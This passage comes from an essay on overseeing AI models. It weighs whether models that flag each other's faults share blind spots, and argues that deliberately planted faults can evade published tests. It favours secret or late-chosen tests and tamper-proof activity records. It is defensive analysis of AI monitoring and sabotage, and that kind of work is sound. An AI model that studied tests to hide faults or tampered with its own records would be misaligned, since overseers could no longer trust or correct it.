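An optimist could reasonably reply, for now, that people can still read whatever the models flag, and that nobody has shown that the models' shared blind spots include dangerous faults. Kim, Goel and Kohli measured errors on exam questions and on judgements about sentences, which may be a poor guide to errors about sabotage. Together, the checks would probably catch most of the serious accidental faults in current models, provided that companies carry them out. Of these checks, only the tests on planted faults are already easy for outsiders to repeat.

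Deliberate faults are harder to catch, because their maker can study the published tests and look for what they leave out. The best defense is to keep some tests secret and choose others late, as Wheeler advised for compilers. This requires evaluators who can bring their own models, devise their own planted faults, and see records that the suspect could not have changed. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as their most critical security systems.
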